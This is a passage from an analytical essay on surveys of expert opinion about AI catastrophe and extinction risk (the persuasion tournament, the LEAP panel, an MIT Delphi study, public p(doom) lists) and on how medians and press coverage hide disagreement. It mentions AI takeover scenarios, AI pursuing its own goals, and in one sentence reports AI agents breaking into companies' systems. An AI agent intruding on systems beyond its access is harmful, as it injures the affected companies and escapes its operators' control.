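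Each group's median also depends on who joined the group. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long promoted work on existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account Alexander quotes, wrote that he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, although he met only a fraction of the participants. In summer 2022, users of the public forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of a similarly defined global catastrophe at 30%, more than three times the superforecasters' 9%. Alexander suggests that the site attracts people who already worry about such risks.

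### The spread inside each group

The Institute published the individual answers. An ordinary bar chart of the answers on AI extinction shows little, because half of the superforecasters gave 0.38% or less and fall into one bar next to zero. Plotting the base-ten logarithm of each answer shows the differences within that bar. Among the 88 superforecasters who answered for 2100, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate.

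The 29 AI experts gave higher estimates that were closer together, but they still disagreed widely. Two gave estimates several orders of magnitude below the rest, and far below the typical superforecaster's. The others' estimates were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, so their median of 3% did not reflect a common opinion.

Some participants answered exactly 0%, which has no logarithm, so a logarithmic chart must either leave them out or place them at a made-up value, such as one in a quadrillion. Leaving them out makes the group look more united than it was, because they are the least worried. The made-up value does not affect the median, but it changes any average of logarithms, including the geometric mean of odds. If five of the 88 superforecasters had answered zero, for example, entering them as one in a quadrillion instead of one in a million would reduce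 the geometric mean to about a third of its value. Nothing in the data supports choosing one number over the other.

Disagreement was wider for nearer dates. The AI experts' answers for 2050 were more scattered than those for 2100, and their answers for 2030 spanned about ten orders of magnitude. The 15 specialists in existential risk generally agreed most closely about AI extinction by 2100, with answers within one or two orders of magnitude of each other, but they too were deeply divided about 2030. It is unclear why. Whether AI could cause extinction by 2030 depends heavily on whether very capable AI exists by then, which some people found possible and others absurd. Some of the extra spread may also mean little, because large ratios between very small probabilities often do.

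Careless answers may also have widened the range. Some participants later complained that others had given an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible, and that one had predicted that fewer than 100 more people would ever live. So the factor of 100 billion probably exaggerates the real disagreement. But measures less sensitive to extremes, such as the interquartile range of the logarithms, still show a spread of a factor of ten or more in practically every group, and of several factors of ten among superforecasters on AI. This is larger than the eightfold gap between the two medians for 2100. Reporting one figure for each group shows that superforecasters and AI experts disagree, but hides the larger disagreement within each group.

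### Asking in odds

The organisers also surveyed educated members of the public. One group answered in the ordinary format, as percentages. Its median was 2% for AI extinction by 2100, close to the AI experts' answer, and 5% for extinction from any cause. Another group got the version that *Thousands of AI Authors* mentions, which showed them examples of very unlikely events and then asked for odds in the form "1 in X". Its median for extinction from any cause was about 1 in 30 million, though some readers of the Institute's report quote it as 1 in 15 million. Either figure is roughly a million times lower than the first group's.

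If wording can change the public's estimates by a factor of a million, the experts' 3% might also depend on wording. A commenter on the Institute's announcement asked whether the effect would also appear among superforecasters and experts. An Institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that the effect had surprised the team but was probably smaller for the participants, since most of the experts had already formed opinions and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The commenter agreed that it would be smaller, but said that even a thousandfold drop would make a massive difference, and wondered whether there is "an alternate universe" in which the median AI expert's answer is 1 in 50,000. Nobody had given the odds version to the experts or superforecasters, so the question could not be settled.

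The experiment changed both the format of the answer and the examples, so it cannot show which mattered. The format alone might have changed people's answers, because they usually hear odds for rare events such as winning a lottery and percentages for elections or the weather. But the examples, a list of tiny probabilities, might equally have made them think of smaller ones. Commenters suggested separating the two effects by giving one group percentages with examples of rare events, and another group odds with examples of common ones, such as a coin landing on tails.

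The tournament's participants also saw seven earlier estimates in their background material on AI before they answered, and four of these were exactly 5%. That may have discouraged some people from giving much higher or lower figures. But the superforecasters read the same material and still had a median below 0.5%, so its influence can't have been overwhelming.

### Why the groups did not converge

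Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the report, conclude that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion. They find this puzzling if participants weighed the evidence impartially, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially on questions where they will never be proven wrong. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

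That evidence concerns only one side. The superforecasters may have been just as keen to confirm their belief that new technologies usually disappoint, and McCluskey says many of them suspected that recent progress in AI was hype. A habit of looking for confirmation also does not show which side was mistaken.

Several participants blamed the format. McCluskey thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions, and would have preferred to concentrate on a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Others who commented on the announcement recalled exchanging written notes in teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous users, and waiting more than a week for replies. One commenter reported that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange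 ideas. These complaints are reasonable, but the tournament can't show whether a better format would have brought the two groups closer together.

Before the tournament, Alexander put the chance of extinction through AI at 33%. He took the results seriously and decided that neither the incentives nor the forecasters were to blame for the low figures. He lowered his estimate to between 20% and 25% but did not fully defer to the forecasters, and he noted that they had also refused to defer to each other.

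### How people quoted the results

The tournament produced medians for several questions, and people can easily attach a figure to the wrong one. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, did this in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. He first gives 6% and 1%, correctly, as the experts' and superforecasters' medians for extinction from any cause. Later, giving the AI results from memory, he says he thinks they were "6% for AI experts and 1% for superforecasters". Those figures are twice the AI experts' actual median and 2.6 times the superforecasters'. A listener of both passages would conclude that the participants attributed practically all of the extinction risk to AI.

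Alexander first gives the medians for AI extinction as 0.4% and 3%. He later writes that the tournament "estimated 0.3 - 5%" and treats 5% as the highest figure it could justify, without explaining where the 5% comes from. A range is a good way to summarise the results, but his suggests that the participants' answers lay between 0.3% and 5%, when about half of the superforecasters were at or below 0.38% and some AI experts were close to certainty. He also compares the participants' figures for extinction from any cause with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 16%, which Alexander describes as a chance of extinction by 2100. Ord's figure runs to 2120 and covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is a broader outcome.

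The 3% figure came from the tournament's AI experts, who were only 29 of its 169 participants. The 88 superforecasters had a better forecasting record, and their figure of 0.38% could just as easily be reported as the tournament's answer. Pooling the two groups would not have resolved the disagreement. Superforecasters would have made up three quarters of the combined panel, so its median would probably have been much closer to their figure than to the AI experts'.

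A passage that Alexander reproduces says that the median superforecaster's estimate of the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1% on the assumption that human-level AI exists by 2070. Both figures are right, but 0.38% is the median of all the superforecasters, while 1% is the median of only those who answered the later survey. That smaller group's median started at 0.225%, so it more than quadrupled, while the passage makes the increase look less than threefold.

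### Which group was more accurate

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute used them to compare the groups in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than the public, whose score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's.

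Participants from both groups underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what happened. The first three rows are standard tests of language models on competition mathematics, general academic knowledge and understanding of long texts. The fourth is a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
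|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts clearly less wrong on AI but more wrong on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove directly from the air that year was 0.60 million tonnes and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

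The AI experts' better record on AI is only weak evidence that their 3% deserves more trust than the superforecasters' 0.38%, because the superforecasters gave only 1% even when they assumed that human-level AI would exist by 2070. Someone can be badly wrong about the speed of progress without being wrong about its dangers. The Institute also compared every participant's accuracy with their long-range forecasts and found correlations that were all close to zero, none of them statistically significant. Among the public, people with more accurate forecasts did tend to give lower risk estimates, but that does little to settle a dispute between experts and superforecasters who were about equally accurate.

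Participants who were worried about existential risk and those who were not largely agreed in their forecasts of 45 shorter-run indicators, so the outcomes could hardly show which group was right about 2100. Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted others' answers, do not settle the question either. People with higher scores tended to give lower risks, and the best-scoring fifth of the superforecasters had a median of only 0.088% for AI extinction by 2100. But superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They form a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other, so their higher scores may show only that they know each other well.

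The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat a rule that predicted no change, but it did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. The rules were hard to beat partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly.

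This is a good argument for pooling when people's errors fall on both sides of the truth and the truth eventually becomes known. Forecasters can often use past data on such questions, and Alexander points out that the tournament's two groups answered them similarly. For example, they agreed on the extent of global warming and roughly agreed on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. They disagreed on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, where nothing comparable had happened before. The median's success on the 38 questions is little evidence of how far to trust it on those risks.

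More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he has, both groups will have underestimated AI again, the experts by less, but the forecasts for 2100 will still be unresolved.

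## Two expert panels of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys the same people every month and is due to run until 2028. That September, MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then answer again. Both projects collected a lot of information about how experts disagree, but the press mostly reported their pooled figures.

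### Who answers LEAP, and how far apart they are

The panel has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, employees of AI companies and policy researchers. It also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. Not all of them take part in every wave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part in August and September 2025. Its charts show each group's median and interquartile range.

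One question concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved problems in mathematics. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to, by 2040, but the forecasts varied widely. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less and a quarter gave 81% or more. A tenth gave 10% or less and a tenth gave 95% or more.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) measured the experts' individual uncertainty separately from the disagreement between them, and found that each accounts for roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts. So even if the experts all agreed, about half of the variation would remain.

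Giving each profession its own median would also hide the disagreement, because experts disagree widely within each profession. The Institute compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers in pairs on each question about AI progress. Only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can also show who has changed their mind, which the AI Impacts surveys could not. In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first wave about how important AI will be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' mean rose only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06, but 15% of participants moved up and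 11% moved down by more than a level.

### A share of the panel published as a probability

LEAP's first wave described three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. In November 2025 the Institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

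Yarrow Bouchard pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) that the survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average answer of 23% was therefore a predicted share of votes, not the probability of a scenario. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that she has a 55% chance of winning.

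titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that the report had mixed up three questions. Its main text gave the result as the probability that progress will be rapid. A footnote described the question as the probability that panelists will choose "rapid". The panelists had actually received a question about how many of them will choose it.

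Even a perfectly logical forecaster would give different answers to these questions. In titotal's example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They also think the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it is not. Their probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or about 36%.

For the share of votes, suppose the same person expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% to choose it otherwise. The average of these, weighted by 23% and 77%, is 35%. That is the best answer if the organisers score forecasts by squared error, as LEAP does. If they scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, even though the person's opinion about AI would be the same.

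Readers also can't infer a respondent's opinion from their answer. An answer of 23% could come from someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance and expects the panel to be unanimous either way, or from someone who is sure that progress won't be rapid and expects 23% of the panel to get it wrong.

The panelists may not have noticed any of this. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. titotal suspects that many others answered the simpler question of how likely rapid progress is.

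The Institute changed the three affected passages. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose the rapid scenario. But the team defended the question because the Institute can score the forecasts by counting the panel's votes, even though people may still argue in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger added that asking a panelist what his peers will say is useful even if he would choose "rapid" himself whatever happened. Karger also thought the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings.

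The argument about scoring is a good one, and titotal accepts it, but it justifies asking the question about votes only alongside the direct one, as titotal recommends. The corrected sentence describes the question accurately, but the results still mix answers to two different questions, because nobody knows which panelists answered which. This was one of 18 questions in the report, but it was one of the few about AI progress in general, so it was among the most likely to be quoted.

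Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario already includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Panelists who expected less than that had no scenario that matched their view, and if they voted for "slow", they would appear to endorse a fairly optimistic forecast. The correction does not address this objection.

### The AGI date and its condition

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined this as a commercial AI system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Respondents first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists. They then estimated the year in which this would happen, if it does.

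Experts and superforecasters both gave a median probability of 80% that the panel would come to agree. If it does, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The heading above this result in the Institute's summary mentions that most experts expect AGI before 2100, but it gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050" without the condition that the panel agrees.

| Panel agrees that AGI exists by | If it agrees before 2100 | Without that assumption |
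|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The middle column contains the experts' forecasts, and the right-hand column multiplies them by 80%. Without the condition, the chance of AGI by 2050 falls from 50% to 40%. It reaches 50% in the late 2050s if the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065.

The right-hand column is a rough calculation, because the expert with the median probability and the expert with the median year may be different people. Dropping the condition also hides some of the experts' disagreement. Suppose two experts both answer 2050, but one is certain that the panel will agree before 2100 and the other gives this a 40% chance. The first sees a 50% chance of agreement by 2050, and the second sees a 20% chance. The second thinks the panel probably won't agree this century, yet the results show both as expecting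 AGI in 2050.

The years 2039 and 2065 come from the experts' own uncertainty about the date, though they are easy to mistake for the interquartile range of the experts' answers. If every expert had given exactly these three dates, the figures would be the same.

Like the question about scenarios, this one is about what other panelists will say. It does ask for a probability, so the 80% can be read as one. But that probability combines the chance that AGI arrives with the chance that most panelists recognise it, so someone who expects experts to keep making their criteria for AGI stricter should give a lower figure than their own probability of AGI.

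### Catastrophe figures in the press

LEAP ran its survey on major risks from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It used the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median forecasts for a catastrophe caused by AI under slow and under rapid progress. In September, Bloomberg reported the medians without any assumption about the pace of progress, and the Greek news site Insider.gr covered its article.

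| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, no assumption | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

For 2100, the experts' median is about twice the superforecasters'. The experts' median is five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, so the assumption about progress changes the median more than the choice of group does.

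Superforecasters were less worried than experts about some risks, but not all. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, compared with medians of 62% among experts and 35% among the public.

Bloomberg published its article after a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. It asked whether AI will kill us all and concluded that it probably won't, but that the odds are disturbingly high. It presented LEAP's figures as the best available attempt at a forecast. It gave both groups' medians and stated the definition correctly, which is much better than the coverage of the AI Impacts surveys. But LEAP's figures don't measure the chance that AI kills everyone, because they also include every scenario in which AI kills a tenth of humanity and the rest survive.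 That chance must be lower, and the figures don't show by how much.

The article, at least as Insider.gr retold it, also gives no spread. It mentions the head of a safety team at Anthropic who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, far higher than the expert median of 2% for a much smaller catastrophe by 2050. Readers can't tell whether he would be an outlier on the panel or whether a quarter of the experts would agree with him. The Institute's own summary of the wave would hardly have helped, because it also consists mostly of medians. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) made a similar complaint about an earlier wave, arguing that the blog post had lost nuances in the full report. Good Judgment is an interested party, since its business is superforecasting, but the risk summary has the same weakness.

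### Three anonymous rounds at MIT

The Delphi method is meant to let experts learn from each other without the pressures of a meeting. Participants see the group's answers and reasons and may revise their own, but they don't know who gave which answer, so they can't defer to the most senior person.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, each rater divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They did this twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies take "pragmatic",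 cost-effective measures.

The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, participants received charts of the previous round's answers along with the written comments, and could change their ratings. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

The rounds were meant to remove disagreements caused by misunderstood definitions and leave the real ones. The experts ended up close together on some questions. For ratings of who is vulnerable to a risk, the team defined consensus as at least 90% of answers within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and most answers exactly on it. Where the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings met this standard, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference arises because a median at the end of the scale leaves room for dissent on only one side.

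The team set no such standard for the probability of harm. Experts still disagreed sharply about the likelihood of catastrophe, especially for risks without a historical record, such as AI systems that pursue their own goals. The comments on that risk show why another round might not have helped. Some experts predicted that AI systems could mount sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2030, while others thought that AI has no goals of its own and that any harm comes from the human values built into it. Saeri and colleagues conclude that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" these disagreements. The study's design may also have helped preserve them, because the later rounds showed people their earlier answers already filled in, and leaving an answer alone is easier than changing it.

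### The claim about 18 risks

The study's most prominent finding is that, under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% probability of leading to catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic measures, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. These percentages are means. Dangerous capabilities had the highest probability, at 21.5%, followed by weapons and cyberattacks at 21.0%.

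A worried minority could have raised the mean for some of these risks above 10%. If 70 of 80 raters gave a risk a 2% chance of catastrophe and the other ten gave it 75%, the mean would be about 11%. The risk would count among the 18, although seven out of eight raters thought a catastrophe very unlikely. Reporting a median and an interquartile range beside each mean would show whether this had happened.

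Saeri and colleagues instead give 95% confidence intervals, which, like the tournament's, do not show how much the raters disagreed. The interval for false information, one of the five most severe risks, runs from 8.9% to 18.1%. That range includes 10%, so the count of 18 is uncertain.

Averaging also makes it harder to tell disagreement from individual uncertainty. Because the averaged answers put substantial probability on both moderate and catastrophic harm, Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts were uncertain about how severe the harm would be. But the average would look the same if half of the experts confidently expected moderate harm and the other half confidently expected catastrophe. Since the paper later reports sharp divergence about catastrophe, at least some of the spread in the averaged answers must come from disagreement.

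The press and MIT's own website presented the result as the whole panel's judgment. A headline in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* states that 18 of 24 risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%, as if this were a property of the risks, though the text below attributes it to the experts and a chart caption mentions the mean. IDM, an Australian trade publication, reported that a panel of 272 experts had found a "very real risk" of an international catastrophe within five years and had judged 18 of the risks more than 10% likely to cause one. No more than 163 experts rated any one risk, and some of them probably gave it a probability far below 10%.

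IDM did include the unusually broad definition of catastrophe. More than a million deaths would qualify, but so would more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A reader who saw only the word "catastrophe" might imagine something close to extinction. Both IDM and the introduction by Saeri and colleagues report that the Institute's earlier tournament put the chance of extinction from AI near 3%. That was the AI experts' median, and neither includes the superforecasters' 0.38%.

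Saeri and colleagues warn against adding the 18 risks together, because they did not ask the panel for the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, and the risks are probably linked. If each risk had a 10% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85%. If all 18 always happened together, it would be 10%. The study can't show where the panel's opinion lies between these two figures.

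### How the two designs compare

| | LEAP | MIT Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Experts, superforecasters and the public, as separate groups | Specialists in AI risk, as one group |
| How often | Every month, mostly with new questions | Three rounds of the same questions |
| Main figure | Median of each group | Mean of those who rated the risk |
| Spread | Interquartile range in the full reports | Averaged distribution, confidence interval for the mean |
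| "Catastrophe" | More than 10% of people die within five years | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm |

Another advantage of LEAP is that some of its forecasts can be checked soon. In the spring 2026 wave, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would be able to complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A preview of one of Anthropic's models reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* likewise reports that AI had outpaced most panelists' near-term expectations on benchmarks. Such results show which panelists expected too little progress, but, as with the tournament, they are little help in judging who is right about catastrophe. The Delphi forecasts run until September 2030, and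 even then it will be hard to decide whether something like a "global loss of privacy" has occurred.

LEAP's question closest to the Delphi panel's concerns an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it happens by 2031, which implies roughly 15% by 2031. The Delphi panel's mean for dangerous capabilities alone was 21.5% by 2030, although its threshold was 1 million deaths.

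The figures differ partly because the Delphi definition includes harm to democracy and privacy, which LEAP's does not. The Delphi figure is also a mean rather than a median, and it comes from people rating the risks they specialise in. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be more worried than other experts. The 15% and the 21.5% are therefore not directly comparable as measures of expert opinion on AI.

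## Public lists of individual p(doom) figures

Unlike surveys and panels, several websites publish named people's p(doom) figures side by side without pooling them. The figures run from almost zero to almost 100%, a range that a median hides. But the compilers collected the figures from interviews, books and social media posts, so the people listed answered different questions, and they were not chosen to represent AI researchers or any other group.

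### Who is on the lists

Scott Alexander's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) includes an early list of eight estimates, six from individuals and two from groups. The lowest is 2%, from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and the highest is the "above 90%" that Alexander attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Alexander wanted to show how much people who already worry about AI disagree, so he left out those who put the risk at zero. He warned that the list wrongly made everyone except Yudkowsky appear to be at 50% or below, because he had trouble thinking of other very worried people who were famous enough and had given a number in public.

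PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, publishes a *List of p(doom) values* that ranks 22 people's estimates from highest to lowest and links to the source of each. The ranking also includes four group estimates and five familiar dangers. One of the dangers, ten rounds of Russian roulette, is listed just above Dan Hendrycks, the head of the Center for AI Safety, who gives more than 80%. The chance of dying in those ten rounds is about 84% if the player spins the cylinder each time, which can be calculated from the six chambers. Hendrycks's figure is a judgment about something that has never happened, and ranking the two together makes them look like the same kind of number. The group estimates also differ in kind, since three are means and the superforecasters' 0.38% is a median.

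The longest list is a table in a volunteer-edited online encyclopedia. In autumn 2026 it had 39 names, including scientists, company heads, journalists and a live streamer. Thirteen gave 50% or more and four gave less than 1%. With each range counted at its midpoint, the median is 20%, four times the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023.

A list of named estimates shows who disagrees, which a summary figure can't. PauseAI describes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun as the three godfathers of AI because their work underlies modern machine learning. Hinton has given figures between 10% and more than 50%, Bengio has given 20%, and LeCun is listed at below 0.01%. In the 2025 survey of AI experts, those who knew little about AI safety research tended to be less worried, but ignorance of machine learning can't explain a gap of more than a thousandfold between these three.

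The encyclopedia gives a date for most entries, but some of these dates are later than the estimates themselves. It dates the 5–50% estimate from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, to May 2025, when an editor looked up the source, an online interview from May 2011. It dates Toby Ord's 10% to 2023, when a news article repeated the figure, although he published it in 2020.

### Eight entries compared

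The table shows eight entries from these lists and from one that AI Impacts keeps. The AI Impacts list is the easiest to use because it gives the outcome and the year for each estimate, though it is quoted less often.

| Person and date | Figure or original words | Time span | Outcome | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord, 2020 | 10% | By 2120 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI | None |
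| Joseph Carlsmith, 2022 | More than 10% | By 2070 | Existential catastrophe from advanced, planning AI | None |
| Holden Karnofsky, August 2022 | Little sympathy for odds "under 10% or over 90%" | None | AI takeover | Very powerful AI arrives soon |
| Paul Christiano, April 2023 | About 50% that "humanity has somehow irreversibly messed up our future" | Ten years after powerful AI | Any irreversible damage to the future | Someone builds powerful AI |
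| Yoshua Bengio, July 2023 | "around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic" | None | "Catastrophic" | None |
| Yann LeCun, April 2024 | "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out" | None | Extinction, by implication | None |
| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | 25% that things go "really, really badly" | None | Undefined | None |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | "I personally think it is >10%" | "Within the next decade" | Death of all humans | None |

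A list without definitions would show Ord, Carlsmith and Hubinger all at about 10%. But Ord's figure covers a century, Carlsmith's about half a century and Hubinger's ten years. A constant 10% risk per decade would come to 65% over a century. Hubinger may well not think the risk is constant, but he is clearly much more worried than Ord. Ord's 10% also includes catastrophes that leave people alive, so his figure for extinction alone is probably lower.

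The order of Amodei and Hubinger on a list of p(doom) figures doesn't show which of them is more worried, because their figures are for different outcomes over different periods. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a 25% chance that things go really badly at some point. Hubinger, who works for him, gives more than a 10% chance that everyone is dead within ten years. One person could consistently hold both views.

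Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, is at 10–20% on Alexander's list of March 2023 and at 50% on later ones. The compilers probably recorded different outcomes, rather than a change of mind, because in April 2023 he published several figures together, including about 20% for an AI takeover and the 50% in the table. Karnofsky's entry of 10–90% comes from his description of which odds he finds overconfident in other people, and is not a forecast. Alexander has him at 50%, "on a somewhat related question".

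Two of the people on AI Impacts' list answered the same question. In a 2021 comment on a report by Carlsmith, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at 77%. Carlsmith later put it at "more than 10%". Soares's odds are up to thirty times higher, and differences in definition can't explain the gap.

Some people have more than one figure for the same risk. Hinton's entry in the encyclopedia gives 10–20% as his view after allowing for what others think, and more than 50% as his own impression. The lower figure is therefore already a kind of pooled estimate. If everyone adjusted their answers this way, the listed figures would be closer together than people's own judgments are.

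Roman Yampolskiy's figures range from 99.9% to 99.999999%. Although these look almost identical, the first leaves humanity one chance in a thousand and the second one in a hundred million. He probably did not mean the difference seriously, and it has no practical importance, but it would substantially change the geometric mean of odds for a small group.

People also differ in what they expect humanity to do about the danger. Joep Meindertsma, PauseAI's founder, gives 40%, with a note that the other 60% is largely "we can pause". A software engineer on the encyclopedia's list gives less than 1% for extinction by 2100 because he expects people to find ways to intervene. The two might agree about what would happen if nobody intervened. AI Impacts also lists a 2019 estimate by the researcher Rohin Shah that assumes no extra effort by people who work on long-term risks. Such a figure is a reason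 to make the effort, but someone who read it as a plain forecast would overestimate how likely Shah thought the outcome was.

### People who give no number

A list can include only people who have stated a figure or something a compiler can turn into one, and people who find the question absurd usually haven't. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) reports that LeCun considers any guess a wild one but thinks AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. He is on the lists anyway because of his remark about the asteroid, which somebody probably translated into the "below 0.01%" beside his name. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind appear in the encyclopedia as "more than 0%", which could mean one in a billion or 90%.

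Public lists of p(doom) figures can overrepresent worried people. They have more reason to give a number, since it makes the danger concrete, and interviewers have more reason to ask them for one. Suppose 60 of 100 experts think the risk is negligible and 40 put it at 20%. If 15 of the first group and 30 of the second state a figure publicly, a list of those 45 figures has a median of 20%, even though most of the experts think the risk is negligible. Checking the entries would not reveal the problem, because each one is accurate.

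In 2023, Alexander had difficulty finding famous people above 50%, which skewed his list towards low figures. The encyclopedia's list has ten people above 50%, so this is no longer much of a problem. The lean towards high figures is harder to correct, because there is no record of who declined to answer. A compiler could at least add a section for people who reject the question, with their reasons. For example, LeCun's view that all such guesses are wild is more informative than "below 0.01%".

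Hinton, who is on every current list, largely agrees with LeCun about the numbers. He told CNN in August 2026, in a remark that Scribner quotes, that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", but he still gave an estimate of 10–20%.

Small surveys avoid part of the problem, because the organisers know whom they asked. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, surveyed AI safety researchers in 2021 and published the 44 answers individually. PauseAI's list gives only their mean, and Alexander's "about 30%" for the average person working on alignment is probably the same mean. Both compilers could have shown the separate answers, as their lists do for other estimates.

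In February 2026, a survey of 59 people at a summit found a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The higher mean implies that some answers were far above 25%, but a reader can't tell how many from these two figures alone. The median answer from the audience at the Harvard talk was between 40% and 60%. None of these groups is a sample of AI researchers in general, and the difference between their medians and the 5% from 2023 reflects who was asked at least as much as anything about AI.

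### From a list to an economic model

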